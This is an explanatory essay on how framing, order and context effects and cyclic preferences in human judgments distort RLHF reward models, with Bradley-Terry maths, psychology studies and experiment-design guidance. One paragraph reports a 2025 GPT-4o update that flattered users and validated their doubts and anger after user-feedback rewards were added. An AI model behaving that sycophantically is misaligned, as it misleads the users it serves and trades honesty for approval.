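# Framing, order and intransitivity effects in human moral and preference judgments used for training

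## From human comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems write. A company that builds a chatbot shows people two answers to the same question, asks which is better, and uses many such choices to train the chatbot. Many of the questions are mundane, but some call for a moral judgment. Psychologists have found that both kinds of choice can shift with the wording of the question, the order in which people see the material, and the other options on offer. They have also found that pairwise choices are sometimes circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The standard mathematical model for training on these choices cannot represent these effects, because it gives each answer a single, fixed score.

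### One judgment, followed through

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training in three steps. First, developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it to answer questions. Second, they collect human judgments and fit a *reward model* to them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer on top, and it takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Third, developers have the language model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

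*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, collected judgments from about 1,000 people in 19 countries on prompts where values conflict. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks for a legal way to avoid hiring them. Suppose answer A warns of the legal risk and says plainly that discrimination is wrong, while answer B gives the same warning in a neutral tone and passes no judgment. These hypothetical answers illustrate a conflict in the results. On average, participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, but they also wanted it to stay non-judgmental instead of scolding.

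In one *comparison*, a *rater*, meaning anyone whose judgments go into training, reads two answers to a prompt and picks one. The reward model receives the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the rater's reasons, and usually not the strength of the preference. Lambert describes an early interface at Anthropic in which raters used an eight-point scale from strongly A to strongly B, but the developers reduced each rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

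### The formula and the loss

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The common one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two scores. The chance that a rater chooses A over B is then

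$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is one point ahead, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or about 73%. A lead of two points gives 88%, and three points 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it.

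Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each comparison the developers compute a loss,

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

and adjust the model to bring the average loss down. In words: look up the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made, take its logarithm and flip the sign. With A one point ahead, a rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.31, and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. Every choice of A pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, and every choice of B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. The two pushes cancel when about 73 raters in 100 choose A, so that is the split at which the gap settles at one point. More generally the gap settles at the logarithm of the odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of raters who chose A. A 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.41 and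 a 90/10 split a gap of 2.20. (A real reward model scores thousands of prompts with the same network, so no single pair gets exactly the gap it asks for.)

Developers then train the language model to maximise its expected score from the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. A number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the exact solution, in which the trained model's chance of writing an answer is the starting model's chance multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescaled so that the chances add up to one.

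Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model writes each half the time, and A's reward is one point higher than B's. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes A 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who preferred A. With $\beta = 0.5$ it writes A 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99%. At that last setting the model almost never writes B, even though 27% of raters preferred it, and the choice of $\beta$ has nothing to do with the raters.

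Training amplifies small distortions in the same way. Suppose a quirk of the labelling task raises one answer's score by 0.2, enough to turn an even split among raters into 55 to 45. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model's odds of giving that answer rise by a factor of about 7.4. Practical training only approximates the exact solution, but the direction of the effect is why shifts of a few percentage points matter.

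Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi derive the DPO loss by substituting the solution above into the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO relies on the same assumptions.

### What the formula takes for granted

Lambert thinks the formula often works well as an approximation, and some evidence supports its general shape. Hitzig and colleagues scored answers against criteria participants had rated and written, then had 982 people rank answers to a sample of the prompts. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of the comparisons, and it won more often as the score gap grew. The researchers chose a logistic curve to summarise this pattern, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the relationship than for its exact form.

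The Bradley-Terry model still makes strong assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) starts from the most basic one, that every answer to a given prompt has a fixed score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that comparisons are independent of one another and unaffected by who the rater is. Anything that affects a choice must do so through the two scores. The formula has no term for the instructions, the case the rater judged a minute ago, the side of the screen on which A appeared, or a third answer further down the page. The assumption that a third answer has no effect is called Luce's choice axiom. Fang and colleagues state it for the extension of the model to more than two options, where the relative chance of picking A or B must stay the same whatever else is on the list.

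A reward model's input includes the prompt and the answer, so it can give different scores to two answers that state the same fact in different words. The input doesn't include the question that the developers asked the rater, or the layout of the page. Influences like these are *hidden context*, meaning that they affected the rater's judgment but are missing from the reward model's input.

Three kinds of departure from these assumptions have standard names in psychology.

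A *framing effect* is a change in verdict that comes from describing the same facts in different words. For example, a patient agrees to an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate, but would have refused if told it had a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Position* to explain why human feedback may not record what developers think it records.

An *order effect* is a change in a person's judgment caused by what they saw earlier, or by which option came first or was on the left. For example, a teacher gives an average essay a lower mark because the previous one was brilliant. An order effect within a single comparison is called *position bias*, as when a shopper picks the left of two identical jars because of its position.

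A *context effect* is a change in verdict caused by the format of the task, details of the situation or the other options on offer. For example, a café customer might prefer a small coffee to a medium one but choose the medium when the menu also lists a large. Changing the format alone can also change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people sometimes choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher. One explanation is that people often have no ready-made preference and form one when asked.

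### Why the scores rule out cycles

A *cycle*, or intransitivity, is a set of preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the example of someone who chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. Giving each fruit a single score can't reproduce these choices, because the apple's score would have to be both higher and lower than the cherry's.

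*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a group can have cyclic preferences even when every member is consistent. For example, three friends are choosing dinner. Ann ranks Thai over pizza over sushi, Ben ranks pizza over sushi over Thai, and Cem ranks sushi over Thai over pizza. Two of the three prefer Thai to pizza, two prefer pizza to sushi, and two prefer sushi to Thai. A company that pools comparisons from many raters can get a cycle in the same way.

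Since people do not choose the same way every time, the useful definitions are about frequencies. *Weak stochastic transitivity* holds if, whenever people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* asks for more. Under the same conditions, people must choose A over C at least as often as in the stronger of the other two comparisons:

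$$P(A \succ B) \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P(B \succ C) \ge \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}.$$

*To stay discovered* (2018) gives an equivalent version that is easier to picture. It must be possible to rank the options so that a higher-ranked option is at least as likely as a lower-ranked one to beat any given opponent.

The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong condition. If people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then $r_A - r_B$ and $r_B - r_C$ are both zero or more. Their sum is $r_A - r_C$, which is therefore at least as large as either. A larger gap means a higher probability, so people choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C. With gaps of 1 and 0.5, for instance, people choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 62% of the time, and A over C 82% of the time.

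The model is stricter than strong stochastic transitivity because its 82% is an exact prediction. If people chose A over C only 75% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity would hold but the formula would be wrong. Fang and colleagues point out that $n$ options have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, which the model describes with only $n-1$ free numbers. With four answers, three numbers determine all six probabilities. Replacing the logistic function with another rising curve would change the exact predictions but still rule out cycles, because strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever the chance of winning depends only on the score difference and rises with it.

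A rater can contradict herself without refuting the model, because the formula gives probabilities and predicts many contradictions. If she judges a pair with a score gap of 1 twice, independently, the chance that her two judgments disagree is $2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27$, or about 39%. Cycles also occur by chance. Comparing each pair of the three answers above once produces a cycle about 17% of the time, or 25% if all three scores are equal. But the formula cannot explain some patterns in the frequencies. If raters choose A 73% of the time when it is on the left and 55% of the time when it is on the right, no single score gap fits both numbers. Similarly, no set of scores fits a cycle that persists over many repetitions.

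### Permissible, or merely better

Developers collect both moral verdicts and preferences between answers, which are easy to confuse. A moral verdict answers a question such as "is this permissible?" or "how harmful is this?", while a preference identifies the better of two texts. A rater may find both answers to the manager objectionable and still have to choose one. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer in such data only has to be better than the alternatives shown. The reward model's scores are also only relative. Adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, so no point on the scale marks where acceptable answers begin.

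A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from preferences between answers. In a study of public input, OpenAI asked each participant to rank four answers to a prompt by their own preference, which gives six comparisons. Moral verdicts can enter as ratings or as written principles. In PluriHarms, one of the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues analyse, raters score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, and the researchers regard harm judgments as central to the safety side of RLHF. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has a language model check answers against written principles, for example by asking whether an answer encourages violence. The difference between preferences and moral verdicts affects how far the psychological findings apply to training, because an effect on verdicts about permissibility may be larger, smaller or absent when the task is to choose between two paragraphs of advice.

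Ordinary users also supply judgments, mostly without the instructions that paid raters get. Lambert describes chatbots that occasionally show a user two answers side by side, and the more common thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumb rates a single answer, and it is unclear whether the user is expressing approval, agreement or relief. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added thumbs data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. The company's early assessment was that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, likely amplified the shift.

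Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. According to Lambert, an AI-written label costs less than a cent and a human one a dollar or more, and automatic checks supply rewards in domains with verifiable answers, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) consider preference supervision still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

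## Wording the question and measuring what the wording does

To collect judgments, a developer has to write a description of the case and a question about it. Rewording either one may change raters' answers, even if every fact stays the same. Most of the evidence concerns the description, and much of it comes from studies that use the same hypothetical epidemic.

### The disease problem

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. Each participant chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read this description:

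- With Program A, 200 people will be saved.
- With Program B, there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

Another group read this one:

- With Program C, 400 people will die.
- With Program D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so C is the same programme as A, and D is the same gamble as B. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72% of the first group chose A, but only 22% of the second group chose C.

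The framing effect has held up in later work. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, gave a British version of the problem to 98 people online. The sure option was chosen by 66% of those who read about saving lives and 20% of those who read about deaths. A writer on The Experimental Philosophy Blog recalls that many researchers once saw framing as one example of a general tendency for judgments to shift with many small things, including the decor of the room. The writer still considers framing effects very real but thinks the general picture needs revisiting. Developers should probably attend to a question's wording before incidental details such as the colour of the page.

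Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by reference points. Readers who see the word "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while those who see "die" tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. People tend to avoid risk with gains and take risks to avoid losses, so they favor the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

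Andow's data suggest another possible explanation, that the word "die" makes the harm more salient. After the choice, he asked participants whether particular facts counted for or against each programme. When he described 400 people as dying, 92% agreed that this counted against the sure option, compared with 74% when he described the same people as not being saved. The wording made no significant difference to what people thought counted for or against the gamble, which is a little surprising if attitudes to risk explain the framing effect. Andow rightly treats these results as only suggestive, since each version had about 50 participants.

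Some critics doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400. On those readings both majorities chose sensibly. On average, 200 people are saved and 400 die under the gamble, so the certain programme is at least as good as the gamble under the first wording and at least as bad under the second. The wording may also be a hint, since an official who announces that 200 people will be saved could seem to be recommending the programme.

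McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to argue this separately for each study, and that it wouldn't change the size of the measured effects anyway. This reply only partly settles the matter for training data, because the labels shift whatever the cause, but the right remedy depends on it. If raters read "200 people will live" as "at least 200 people will live", the developer can state both outcomes ("200 people will live and 400 will die"). If reference points are the cause, the order and emphasis of the two outcomes might still matter.

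### How large the effect is across studies

The disease problem is famous partly because its framing effect is so large. To find the typical size of such effects, McDonald and colleagues searched three databases, screened 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants.

An experiment qualified if it described the same moral scenario once in positive terms, such as lives saved, and once in negative terms, such as lives lost, with the same expected outcome. The scenario had to concern harm, fairness, dishonesty, social duties or purity. The researchers excluded experiments that changed the facts, such as the number of workers on a railway track, and experiments that measured behaviour in economic games. They also excluded decisions about oneself, such as a patient's decision about his own operation, but included decisions made on a patient's behalf.

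They excluded studies that asked only for a preference, too. This limits what the results can say about reward models, which learn from preferences. (The line is blurry, since the disease problem asks which programme people would "favor", and it counts.)

The researchers expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. When different people read the two versions, the pooled effect was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57), which is conventionally a medium effect. When the same people read both, it was 0.67, but that figure uses a different standard deviation, so the two aren't comparable.

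About 80% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies, and the rest was sampling error. The estimated real variation implies a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1. Some pairs of wordings therefore have no effect or a small one in the opposite direction, while others change verdicts a great deal. Petrinovich and O'Neill had already found similar variation in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (1996), where they described identical outcomes with either "kill" or "save". Whether the effects appeared, and how strong they were, seemed to depend on what each problem brought to mind.

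McDonald and colleagues tested whether characteristics of the studies explained the variation, and most didn't. The effect was 0.51 when lives were at stake and 0.43 when they weren't, a difference that chance could explain. Students and non-students didn't differ significantly. Online and in-person studies both came out at 0.50, which matters because many raters work online. The original disease problem produced a significantly larger effect than all other scenarios combined, 0.55 against 0.46.

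Hiring experts may not help. In the types of scenario that Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) studied, even high levels of academic expertise on the issues did not appear to reduce framing effects.

The comparison between scenarios also shows how narrow the evidence is. Of the 243 effects, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions with, for example, a different catastrophe or number of lives. Only 36, about 15%, came from other scenarios. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence about the disease problem and close variants of it, but much weaker evidence about lying, loyalty or whether a chatbot should scold its user.

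Publication bias is the other problem. Small studies with small effects were mostly missing from the published record, and a suspicious number of results were at the threshold of statistical significance. The researchers used trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results are symmetrical around their average. Adding 93 of these reduced the pooled effect from 0.50 to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28. The correction assumes that the asymmetry comes from missing studies, so 0.22 is imprecise, but it is a better planning figure than 0.50.

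What does an effect of 0.22 do to a set of labels? A standard conversion for two-way choices multiplies *d* by $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.81, to get a difference in log odds. Log odds are also the unit of the gap between two scores in the Bradley-Terry model. The result in percentage points depends on where the raters start. If the two wordings pull an even split in opposite directions, the figures are:

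| Effect | Cohen's *d* | Difference in log odds | Share choosing the option under each wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, as published | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% and 39% |
| Pooled, after correction | 0.22 | 0.40 | 55% and 45% |

The corrected effect therefore changes the result by about 10 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. The change is smaller when raters mostly agree, since the same difference in log odds reduces a 90% majority to 86%. Converting the original disease problem's 72% and 22% to an effect size gives a *d* of about 1.2, more than twice the uncorrected average. Anyone who uses those percentages to predict the framing effect in their own labelling task will greatly overestimate it.

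### Counting the people who switch

In a *between-subject* design, each person reads only one version of the question, so nobody observes how that person would have answered the other. A 10-point difference between groups therefore doesn't mean that 10% of people would change their minds.

The disease problem shows how much this leaves open. Suppose everyone who is sensitive to the wording is sensitive in the same direction. Then 22% of people choose the sure option either way, 28% choose the gamble either way, and 50% switch. But the same totals could arise if 72% of people chose the sure option only when they read about saving, 22% chose it only when they read about deaths, and the remaining 6% always gambled. In that population 94% of people switch. More generally, if shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ choose an option under the two wordings, the proportion of switchers $s$ can be anywhere in the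 range

$$|p_1 - p_2| \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(p_1 + p_2,\; 2 - p_1 - p_2).$$

If 55% of one group choose an answer under one wording and 45% of another group choose it under a different wording, the share of people whose answer depends on the wording could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The difference between groups sets only the minimum. McDonald and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier meta-analysis, which treated the difference between groups as the share of people whose intuitions change and concluded that about 80% of people don't change theirs.

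Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subject designs alone can't give an accurate estimate of moral framing effects. They tested four types of moral framing effect in a *within-subject* study, in which the same people judge under different framings. They concluded that the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. The restriction to "some" judgments fits the wide variation in the meta-analysis. They also describe all earlier work on moral framing as between-subject, which is hard to reconcile with the 19 within-subject articles that McDonald and colleagues found.

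Within-subject designs can underestimate or overestimate how often a rewording changes people's answers. A participant who remembers the first version may repeat her answer to seem consistent, which hides switching. People also change their answers for no visible reason, which inflates it. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) repeated dilemmas after about a week, changing only the characters' names. In some of them, between 10% and 20% of participants moved to the opposite side of the scale. So if 25% of raters reverse their verdict after a rewording, many of them might have reversed it anyway.

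### Verdicts and the reasons behind them

Framing may affect people's final verdicts more than their judgments about the considerations behind them. Someone might waver over whether to sacrifice one person for five, yet never doubt that a death counts against an action. The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake predicted something like this, and Andow tested it.

The clearest comparison came from the disease problem, where the wording changed people's views about what mattered, but much less than it changed their choices. It shifted the share who chose the sure option by 46 points. It shifted agreement that the 400 deaths counted against that option by 18 points, and agreement with each of the other three statements about relevance by 10 points or less.

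Andow also used trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a woman called Abigail sacrifices one. Replacing "Abigail" with "you" had no detectable effect on what people thought was relevant. The order of the cases had some effect in two of three experiments. In one of them, 93% of participants who judged the milder case first agreed that saving five lives was a reason for Abigail to push a button that diverts the trolley, compared with 75% of those who first considered pushing a man off a bridge.

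He cautiously concluded that the burden of proof now lies with those who think judgments about relevance are badly unstable. His caveats are substantial. Failing to find an effect doesn't show that none exists, and it is unusually obvious in these cases that deaths matter. In one experiment, about a fifth of participants also agreed that a consideration counted in one trolley case but not in another where it was equally present. Still, the results are a reason to ask raters what matters as well as which answer they prefer, as OpenAI did when it collected criteria alongside rankings in CoVal.

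The wording of Andow's own question may also have affected the answers. Surprisingly many participants denied that a bystander's death "counts against" the action that causes it, and Andow suspected that some were answering a question about permissibility. In a later experiment he explained that a person can have moral reasons both for and against an action, and asked whether the death was "at least one moral reason" against it. Among participants who saw the button case first, agreement rose from 71% to 90%. Agreement that saving five people counted in favour rose from 82% to 93%. The samples were separate and recruited months apart, so the comparison isn't a proper experiment. But the increases are at least as large as the corrected framing effect, and the clearer question was apparently the only change he made.

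### Changing only the question

*It's not right but it's permitted* lists studies that ask whether an act is appropriate, right, or permissible, or whether the participant would be willing to do it, and notes that researchers treat these terms as synonyms when interpreting the answers. Evidence on whether people treat them as synonyms is mixed, so a developer who changes "acceptable" to "right" halfway through a project may have started collecting a different kind of judgment.

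Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, made use of this sensitivity. They reasoned that if a training method assumes people choose in a certain way, developers could design the task so that people do choose that way.

Their raters watched a vehicle move around a grid and compared two short paths. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching a marker. A rater could judge a path by the points it collected, which the researchers call its *partial return*, or by how far it fell short of the best possible play, which they call its *regret*. Each standard gives a preference model that uses the Bradley-Terry logistic formula, with partial return or regret in place of the score.

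In a made-up example, the partial return and regret models predict opposite choices. The vehicle starts ten moves from the marker. Path 1 goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, for −3 + 1 = −2 points. Path 2 goes three moves towards the marker, for −3 points. Path 1's partial return is one point higher, so the partial return model predicts that 73% of raters will choose it. But Path 1 leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the marker, so the best possible final total is −2 − 13 + 50 = 35. After Path 2 it is −3 − 7 + 50 = 40. Path 1 therefore has a regret of 5 and Path 2 has none, so the regret model predicts that more than 99% of raters will choose Path 2.

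In the experiment on wording, nine raters per group answered one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The first wording was the control, the second directed raters towards partial return, and the third towards regret. The researchers had taught all the raters the true points, so they could measure how well each preference model predicted the choices, using the same kind of loss that developers use to fit a reward model.

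The question about immediate outcomes moved choices towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making moved them towards regret by a smaller amount, which could be due to chance. With either question, a reward function learned from the resulting data led to near-optimal play more often than one learned from the control data.

A follow-up with ten raters per group added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, so that a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up as well as the points along the way. This wording shifted choices significantly towards regret, which wasn't the target, and only insignificantly towards the intended standard.

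These experiments are small, and their significance tests compare individual judgments even though each rater supplied many, so a few unusual raters could account for much of a difference. The two leading questions also differ from the control in meaning, since "immediate outcomes" and "decision-making" refer to different things, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. It is closer to the effect of a company changing its instructions from "pick the more helpful answer" to "pick the answer you prefer".

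Stronger interventions had clearer effects. When the researchers displayed the partial return or regret beside each path, raters' choices shifted significantly towards the quantity shown. Real developers can't do this, because they don't know the true reward. Teaching raters to calculate one of the quantities also shifted their choices towards it in the same game. In a new game with a spaceship, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had tired the raters out.

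Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how a rater uses her underlying reward function to make a choice, and leave the function itself alone. This is their answer to the concern that they are telling raters what to prefer and then recording that they prefer it. The answer is convincing in their game, because a coin is worth one point whichever question the rater reads, and "better immediate outcomes" only specifies which calculation she should report.

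The claim that a question's wording leaves a rater's reward function unchanged is less convincing for moral judgments, because raters aren't given point values for actions such as scolding a sexist manager. Many of their answers may be *constructed preferences*, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. If so, the question may supply some of those considerations, and there may be no fixed reward function to preserve. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research that treats such judgments as survey measurements instead of readings of a stable preference.

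But raters apply some standard even when the question isn't leading. In the spaceship game, raters who had no special training and saw no leading question made choices more in line with regret than with partial return. A developer who asks only "which do you prefer?" therefore gets judgments by a standard the developer didn't choose. Choosing the standard openly seems better, as long as the developer reports the wording and checks how it affects the judgments.

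### Testing a pair of wordings

A developer can test the effect of wording with a simple experiment, for example by comparing raters' responses to "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is worse?". If there are only two answers and raters can't call a tie, the questions are logically equivalent because rejecting one answer means choosing the other. Descriptions of cases are harder to make equivalent. Both versions should state the whole outcome, and it helps to ask a few people what they think each version implies before the test begins.

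The developer assigns the wordings at random. If the London office gets one version and the Nairobi office the other, the comparison mixes the effect of the wording with differences between the offices. The developer should store the wording with each judgment. Otherwise the wording becomes hidden context, and the reward model learns from a mixture of judgments that aren't labelled by wording.

Next comes the estimate. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of raters who favour answer A under the two wordings, with $n$ raters in each group. The estimated effect is $p_1 - p_2$, and its standard error is

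$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Suppose 400 raters see each wording, and A wins 60% of the time under "better" and 50% under "worse". The difference is 10 points and the standard error is 3.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. The wording probably matters, but the developer can't yet tell whether the effect is small or large.

A 10-point shift is a sensible size to plan for, since it is roughly what the corrected meta-analysis implies for an evenly divided question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 45% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

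$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.495}{0.01} \approx 389$$

raters, or 778 in total. A 5-point shift needs about 1,570 per group. A shift as large as the one in the original disease problem needs only about a dozen, which is why it works as a classroom demonstration and why a small pilot can miss the effects that developers are more likely to face.

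These numbers hold only if each rater makes one judgment. Judgments from the same rater tend to be similar, so 20 judgments from one person contain less information than one from each of 20 people. If each rater makes $m$ judgments and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and each wording needs about 1,130 judgments from 57 raters. The judgments should cover a range of prompts, because a wording that is harmless for one prompt may not be for another.

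To learn how many individual raters switch their answers, the developer needs to ask the same raters again, perhaps a week later. A random half should see the other wording, and the rest should see the same wording twice. The second group shows how often people switch anyway. If 15% of that group switch, and 25% of the raters who saw both wordings do, the rewording accounts for the extra 10 points. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 250 raters in each group.

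## Ordering the cases and placing the options

A developer has to decide in what order raters see the cases and, within each comparison, which answer goes first. The order of the cases can cause *carry-over*, the influence of one case on the judgment of the next, and the placement of the answers can cause position bias. These effects need different remedies, because swapping the answers doesn't prevent carry-over and reshuffling the cases doesn't prevent position bias. The evidence on carry-over is much better, at least for moral judgments.

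### From Push to Switch

Most experiments on carry-over use two versions of the trolley problem. In *Switch*, someone can save five people by diverting the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Push*, the only way to save them is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People tend to accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man, although both actions save five people and kill one.

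Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that order had affected judgments of some cases more than others in earlier experiments. In a 2008 study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged Switch first, but 78% did after judging Push. Just under half accepted pushing the man in either order. Petrinovich and O'Neill's 1996 data had the same pattern. On a scale from −5 to 5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it followed two cases about killing a healthy person to save five others.

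To test the pattern, Wiegmann and his co-authors wrote five cases in which a railway employee called Karl can save three workers by doing something that kills one stranger. They arranged the cases so that each differed only slightly from its neighbours. Half of the 50 participants started with Push and worked towards Switch, and the other half went the opposite way. After each case they rated whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"), and they couldn't go back and change an answer. A separate group of 100 students judged one case each, which gives a baseline without carry-over. These are the average ratings:

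| What Karl would do | Judged alone | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a person off a bridge (Push) | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Drop a person through a trapdoor | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Divert a train with a person inside | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Divert an empty train over a person | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Divert the runaway train (Switch) | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

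Participants who started with Switch gave ratings fairly close to the baseline. Those who started with Push gave lower ratings to every case except Push. The order also reversed the majority verdict on Switch. 17 of 25 participants agreed with diverting the train when they judged it first, and 17 of 25 disagreed when they judged it last.

Individual answers show that the asymmetry arises because participants who started with a "no" were more likely to keep their answer than those who started with a "yes". Of the 20 participants who started by rejecting Push, only three had switched to agreement by the end of the sequence. Of the 17 who started by accepting Switch, 11 had switched to rejection by the time they reached Push.

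Carry-over also lowered ratings of the trapdoor case, which people on average rated slightly below the midpoint when they judged it alone. The researchers had expected carry-over to affect only acts that people normally accept. They concluded that a case is vulnerable to carry-over if people would normally judge it less harshly than the one before it.

The drop in this experiment is probably larger than usual, because the small steps between cases made it hard to see any case as fundamentally different from Push. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) gave 162 people only Switch and Push. Seeing Push first lowered ratings of Switch by 0.60 standard deviations, which is similar to the uncorrected average for wording effects. Seeing Switch first had no detectable effect on ratings of Push.

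### What carries over

One explanation, developed by the psychologist Joshua Greene, is that Push provokes an emotional aversion that lingers and makes the next case seem worse. Switch provokes little emotion, so seeing it first has little effect on how people judge Push.

Wiegmann and Waldmann proposed a structural explanation in 2014. In Push, a single causal chain runs from the push to the man's death to the rescue. In Switch, the lever starts two separate chains, one to the rescue and one to a death. A person who has just condemned Push focuses on the path from the act to the death, finds a similar path in Switch, and judges Switch more harshly. A person who has just approved of Switch focuses on the path that reaches the rescue without going through a death. Push has no such path, so the approval doesn't carry over.

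Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, tested the emotional explanation by having people read an upsetting story before Switch, either about incest between siblings or a newspaper report about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual girl in an online game. Neither story had a detectable effect on the ratings of Switch, which averaged 4.02 when people judged it alone and 3.28 when they judged it after Push. In a later experiment, they rewrote Push so that the man's death saved nobody. This version is surely no less unpleasant to read, yet the average for Switch after it was 4.26, not significantly below the baseline of 4.40. Lingering disgust can't easily explain these results. Wiegmann and Okan inferred that, for the order effect to occur, the earlier case has to involve trading some lives for others.

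They also tested whether people carry a principle over from one case to the next. Rejecting Push, for example, may bring "do not kill" to mind. If so, getting people to think of a principle in favour of acting might make them more lenient in later cases. It didn't, whether participants were asked to justify their verdict on Switch or began with a case in which the only choice was between rescuing three people and rescuing one. But "do not kill" may just be a stronger principle than "save the greater number", so principles could still be part of the explanation.

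The structural explanation does better than the emotional one, but it also has problems. Mihailov and his co-authors replaced Push with a trapdoor case, which involves no physical contact and should provoke less emotion. The gap between the two cases still depended on their order, but neither case's ratings changed significantly, so I consider this weak support.

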